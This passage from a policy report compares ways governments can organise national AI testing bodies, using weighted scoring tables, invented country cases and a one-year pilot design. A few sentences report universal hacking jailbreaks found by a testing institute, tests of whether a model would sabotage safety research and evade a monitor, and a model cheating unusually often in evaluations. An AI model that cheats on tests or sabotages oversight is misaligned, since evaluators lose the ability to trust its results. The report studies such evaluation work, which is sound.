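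| Strong universities | A network | The experts can stay in their jobs |
| Frontier developers in the country | A host agency or new unit, ideally with a legal right of access | Engineers are nearby and national law reaches the models |
| No frontier developers | A network or a small hosted team | Most of the work will be on released products |
| A legislature that acts quickly | A separate agency | The wait for a law is short |
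| A legislature that acts slowly | A host agency or new unit | Ministers can start without a law |
| Frequent changes of government | A separate agency, or a host with its own founding law | A new minister can't easily close it |
| Capable security services that share what they know | A new unit near the head of government | Cleared staff can help design and run secret tests |

These conditions often conflict. Countries that change governments frequently tend to pass laws slowly, so the ones that most need a separate agency may be the least able to create one. Their best option is usually an old agency that is already established by law. Being able to pass laws quickly is only a limited advantage, because a legislature that can create an agency in three months can abolish it just as fast.

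Frontier developers bring a country jobs and tax revenue as well as engineers, so its ministers may not want to hear that a national champion's model is dangerous. A country with frontier developers therefore needs to protect its testers from political pressure more strongly than a country that imports its models.

A country's technical resources are easy to overestimate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between public supercomputers, companies' own clusters and commercial cloud centres because different people can use each. A supercomputer can rank highly in a published list and still be unsuited to AI work or closed to outsiders. Similarly, a university group with many famous papers may have nobody who wants to run the same test every quarter.

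### What AISI and CAISI can and can't show

The most obvious way to judge the arrangements is to compare the records of AISI, a new unit, and CAISI, a team in a host agency. For example, in the safety documents that Transformer compared in July 2026, developers credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving.

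This doesn't show that a new unit is better than a host agency, because the two bodies differed in many other ways, including funding. AISI had almost six times as much as CAISI. Suppose, for illustration, that AISI found six vulnerabilities and that findings rise in proportion to funding. CAISI would then find one on average, and if findings arrive at random, the chance of its finding none is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Budgets alone could therefore explain a gap of this kind.

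The loss of CAISI's director, the reported halt to its publishing and the secrecy of its classified tests could all have widened the gap.

What a tester finds also depends on its access. OpenAI showed AISI its safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies, and live labels from its classifiers. A tester without this help would probably have found less in the same time. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, which came just after AISI moved closer to the prime minister. Anyone judging AISI by that launch would have wrongly concluded that it had become much worse at its job after the move.

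The July documents also show only one point in time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had separate sections for CAISI's and AISI's hacking tests. CAISI was in the same agency in both months.

A fairer test would compare one body before and after a move. AISI went from a science ministry to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 with much the same staff, so a researcher could measure how long its findings took to reach a minister in each place. The comparison would be imperfect because the prime minister and AISI's director also changed that summer. For now, the existing bodies are more useful for showing how an arrangement can succeed or fail than for ranking arrangements.

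### How to score the options

A scoring exercise makes officials say what they want and where they disagree. The total is only as good as their judgements, so they should write those down. Prabhakar and colleagues, who designed a way of scoring national AI policies, define in advance what each score means. They also tie each score to the text that supports it, and record missing evidence and a cutoff date. They exclude a country's wealth, computing power and talent because these don't make its policy better. A government choosing an arrangement should copy the record-keeping but include national conditions in its scoring, because the expertise a host agency offers depends on which agencies the country has.

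The examples below use six criteria, with scores from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First regular test after three years | After about 18 months | Within six months |
| Expertise | Needs outsiders to interpret results | Can run established tests | Can design new tests |
| Access | Released products only | Some unreleased models | Unreleased models without safeguards, and company records |
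| Influence | Findings reach no particular official | A named official reads them | They reach the decision-maker within days |
| Independence | A minister can suppress findings or close the body | Suppressing a finding requires written reasons | A law protects the head, the budget and publication |
| Cost | Pays for its own premises, lawyers and payroll | Shares some of these | Shares nearly all of them |

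Each criterion also has a weight, and the weights add up to 10. The total for an arrangement is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

where *w* is the weight and *s* is the score. Totals can run from 10 to 50. The countries are invented, and all the scores and weights are illustrative.

### A federal state with developers and a measurement agency

This country's measurement agency has tested industrial products for decades, and several frontier developers are headquartered in the country. Its legislature takes years to pass laws on technology. The government mainly wants tests that public buyers and regulators can trust.

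| | Speed ×2 | Expertise ×2 | Access ×2 | Influence ×1 | Independence ×2 | Cost ×1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 + 8 + 8 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 38 |
| New unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 29 |
| Separate agency | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 10 + 1 = 28 |
| Network | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 6 + 3 = 29 |

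The host agency wins easily, but the answer changes if the body's main job is to warn the president about dangerous models. If influence has a weight of *w* out of 10 and the other five criteria share the rest equally, the host agency scores 40 − 2*w* and the new unit scores 28 + 1.2*w*. The new unit moves ahead once *w* passes 3.75. With influence at 5 and each of the other criteria at 1, it wins by 34 to 30.

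A government that wants both regular testing and a quick way to get urgent results to the president could leave the tests in the measurement agency and put a few people near the president to pass those results on. These people should spend part of each month with the testers.

### A centralised state with flexible pay and no developers

This middle-sized country can pay specialists well, and its parliament passes most government bills within a year. It has no frontier developer, and its standards laboratory has little experience with software.

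| | Speed ×2 | Expertise ×2 | Access ×1 | Influence ×2 | Independence ×2 | Cost ×1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| New unit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 + 8 + 3 + 10 + 4 + 3 = 36 |
| Separate agency | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 + 8 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 2 = 33 |
| Network | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 + 6 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 27 |

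The new unit leads narrowly. Moving one point of weight from speed to independence would put the separate agency ahead, 36 to 34. Speed matters most at the start and independence matters more later, so the country can avoid a long argument over the weights by opening a unit now and turning it into an agency once it has a record to protect.

### A small state with two good university groups

This country has very little money for monitoring and few technical civil servants. Two of its universities have strong AI groups, one in security and one in language technology.

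| | Speed ×1 | Expertise ×3 | Access ×1 | Influence ×1 | Independence ×1 | Cost ×3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 12 = 29 |
| New unit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 6 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 23 |
| Separate agency | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 19 |
| Network | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 + 12 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 12 = 35 |

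The network scores highest because it gives the country experts it couldn't otherwise afford. But if the head of one group moves abroad and the network's expertise score falls from 4 to 2, its total drops to 29, the same as the host agency's. The hub should therefore make sure at least two people in each group can run every regular test.

If the prime minister mainly wants quick warnings, the weights might be 2 for speed, 4 for influence and 1 for everything else. The host agency and the new unit then score 30 each, and the network scores 29. Scores this close don't help in choosing between the options, so the government should choose the one that would be easiest to undo.

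A small country also needs something to offer larger institutes if it wants their help. The blog hey.paris argued that Australia's institute needs a niche, such as test methods for countries that import their AI. The obvious niche for this small state is testing models in its own language, since the language group can do this well and a large foreign institute probably won't do it.

### Combining arrangements over time

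Governments can use different arrangements for different jobs. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would do this, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would evaluate models. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add questions about AI to their surveys, and the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would set up shared testing facilities. This split makes sense because each body would do work it already knows.

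A government can also combine arrangements in sequence. A cautious sequence starts with a pilot in a host agency, then adds a hub that brings in universities and other ministries, and ends with a law. Each step costs more and is harder to reverse than the one before, so the government can learn from the early steps before it makes larger commitments.

A pilot is the easiest step to reverse, since a minister can let the contracts end. It becomes harder to stop once officials rely on its figures, because closing it would interrupt the data series. A crisis can also quickly make it permanent. Stix observed that governments facing an unexpected change tend to use existing institutions because that is quicker than creating new ones. If a dangerous model appears eight months into the pilot, the pilot team may become the national testing body before anyone has judged its work. The government should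 therefore choose a host for the pilot that it would accept for years.

A hub is harder to undo because other institutions have made plans around it. Universities have hired people, ministries have signed agreements to share data, and every partner has adopted the same test method. The first partners to join will also have shaped the method to suit their own strengths. A government can limit these problems by giving each agreement an end date and keeping the test questions and data at the hub.

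The reason to establish a monitoring body by law is that only the legislature can undo that law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte said at a hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, but he wanted it to focus on standards, while Obernolte praised its evaluations of models. If Congress passed a law before they settled that difference, it could make the wrong job permanent, or describe both jobs so vaguely that each new director could choose between them.

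The law should therefore come after the body has shown what it does well. The law can also fix practical problems found in earlier steps. For example, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would give federal agencies more authority to hire AI experts and would require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

Starting slowly, with a pilot in an existing agency, could waste a year if the agency is a poor host. Stix suggested that building a new institution for the purpose might be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one. Waiting is also politically risky, because the government that runs the pilot may have lost its majority by the time it wants a law. The middle-sized state above should skip the host agency, since its standards laboratory can't do the work. It could open the unit at once and introduce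 the bill while the minister who wanted it is still in office.

### A one-year pilot

In the small state, the pilot could begin with four people in the communications regulator and one of the university groups. If it goes well, the four people become the hub and the other university joins.

Suppose the benefits agency uses an AI assistant to answer the public's questions. The head of that agency is the named user, and can switch the assistant off, restrict it or leave it alone. The team will measure how often the assistant gives wrong answers about national law, and whether it does worse in the country's minority language. Hey.paris suggested similar questions for Australia, such as how well AI systems in government services handle Indigenous names and regional accents. The pilot needs no special access to a developer's models, so it can start immediately.

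In the first two months, the team writes the questions and the head of the agency writes down what the agency will do in response to each result. If more than 10 percent of answers are wrong, the agency will switch the assistant off. If 3 to 10 percent are wrong, a member of staff will check its answers, and if less than 3 percent are wrong, the agency will make no change. The team then runs the test in months 3, 6, 9 and 12, and within a week of any change the supplier makes to the underlying model.

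The number of questions matters. If the assistant gets 10 percent wrong on a test of *n* questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

A measured rate of 10 percent on a test of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 6 and 14 percent. With 800 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points. A decision as serious as switching off a public service probably justifies the larger test. The team should keep most of the questions the same each quarter, so that a change in the score is less likely to come from a change in difficulty.

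The team should also set aside a month to look for problems the agency head didn't ask about. It might find, for example, that the assistant answers accurately but discourages people from appealing.

### How to judge the pilot

The most important measure is whether the results change decisions. The head of the benefits agency should write down what they plan to do before opening each result, and what they actually decide afterwards. A result that confirms the plan can still be useful, because it might have come out differently. But if all four results confirm the agency's plans, the next test should probably be cheaper or answer a different question.

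The team should also record whether its warnings came early enough for the user to act on them, which requires the date of each warning and the last date for acting. The record should include misses, such as a fault that the agency first read about in a newspaper, and false alarms, because a team can reduce its misses by issuing more warnings. If there are only a handful of warnings in a year, a list with a sentence on each is less misleading than a percentage.

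Errors found later show whether people can rely on the results, but a clean record means very little if nobody has looked for mistakes. Someone outside the team should therefore rerun a tenth of the test and check the marking. A simple check can still miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which only a review of every step would reveal.

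A team deserves credit for throwing out its own bad result. According to OpenAI, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in testing, and METR did not treat the resulting time horizon as a robust measure.

Staff retention matters because the next test depends on people who know how the last one worked. The retention rate is a poor measure for a team of four, since one resignation lowers it from 100 to 75 percent. A more useful question is whether a second person could run the test alone next quarter. Anyone who leaves should also say why.

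Counts of reports and models tested are much easier to collect, which is probably why so many bodies publish them. But a team can raise its report count by splitting one study into three. Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment even though it had produced around 750 reports.

The number of models tested does not show how much each test revealed. On AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent, each with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the exercises barely distinguished the two models. The difference was clearer on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, though ten attempts is still a small number. Judging a team by the number of models it tests would encourage it to run easy tests on many models when the user needs a hard test on one.

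A disappointing pilot can still show what to change. If the results were accurate and prompt but nobody used them, the team needs a different reporting line rather than more testers. Late results often mean the host takes too long to hire people or sign contracts, which is an argument for a new unit. Frequent errors suggest the team needs a university's help. If staff left for better pay, the government should consider a network or an agency with its own pay scale. If the head of the benefits agency never opened the results, the government should find a user who will before it builds anything larger.
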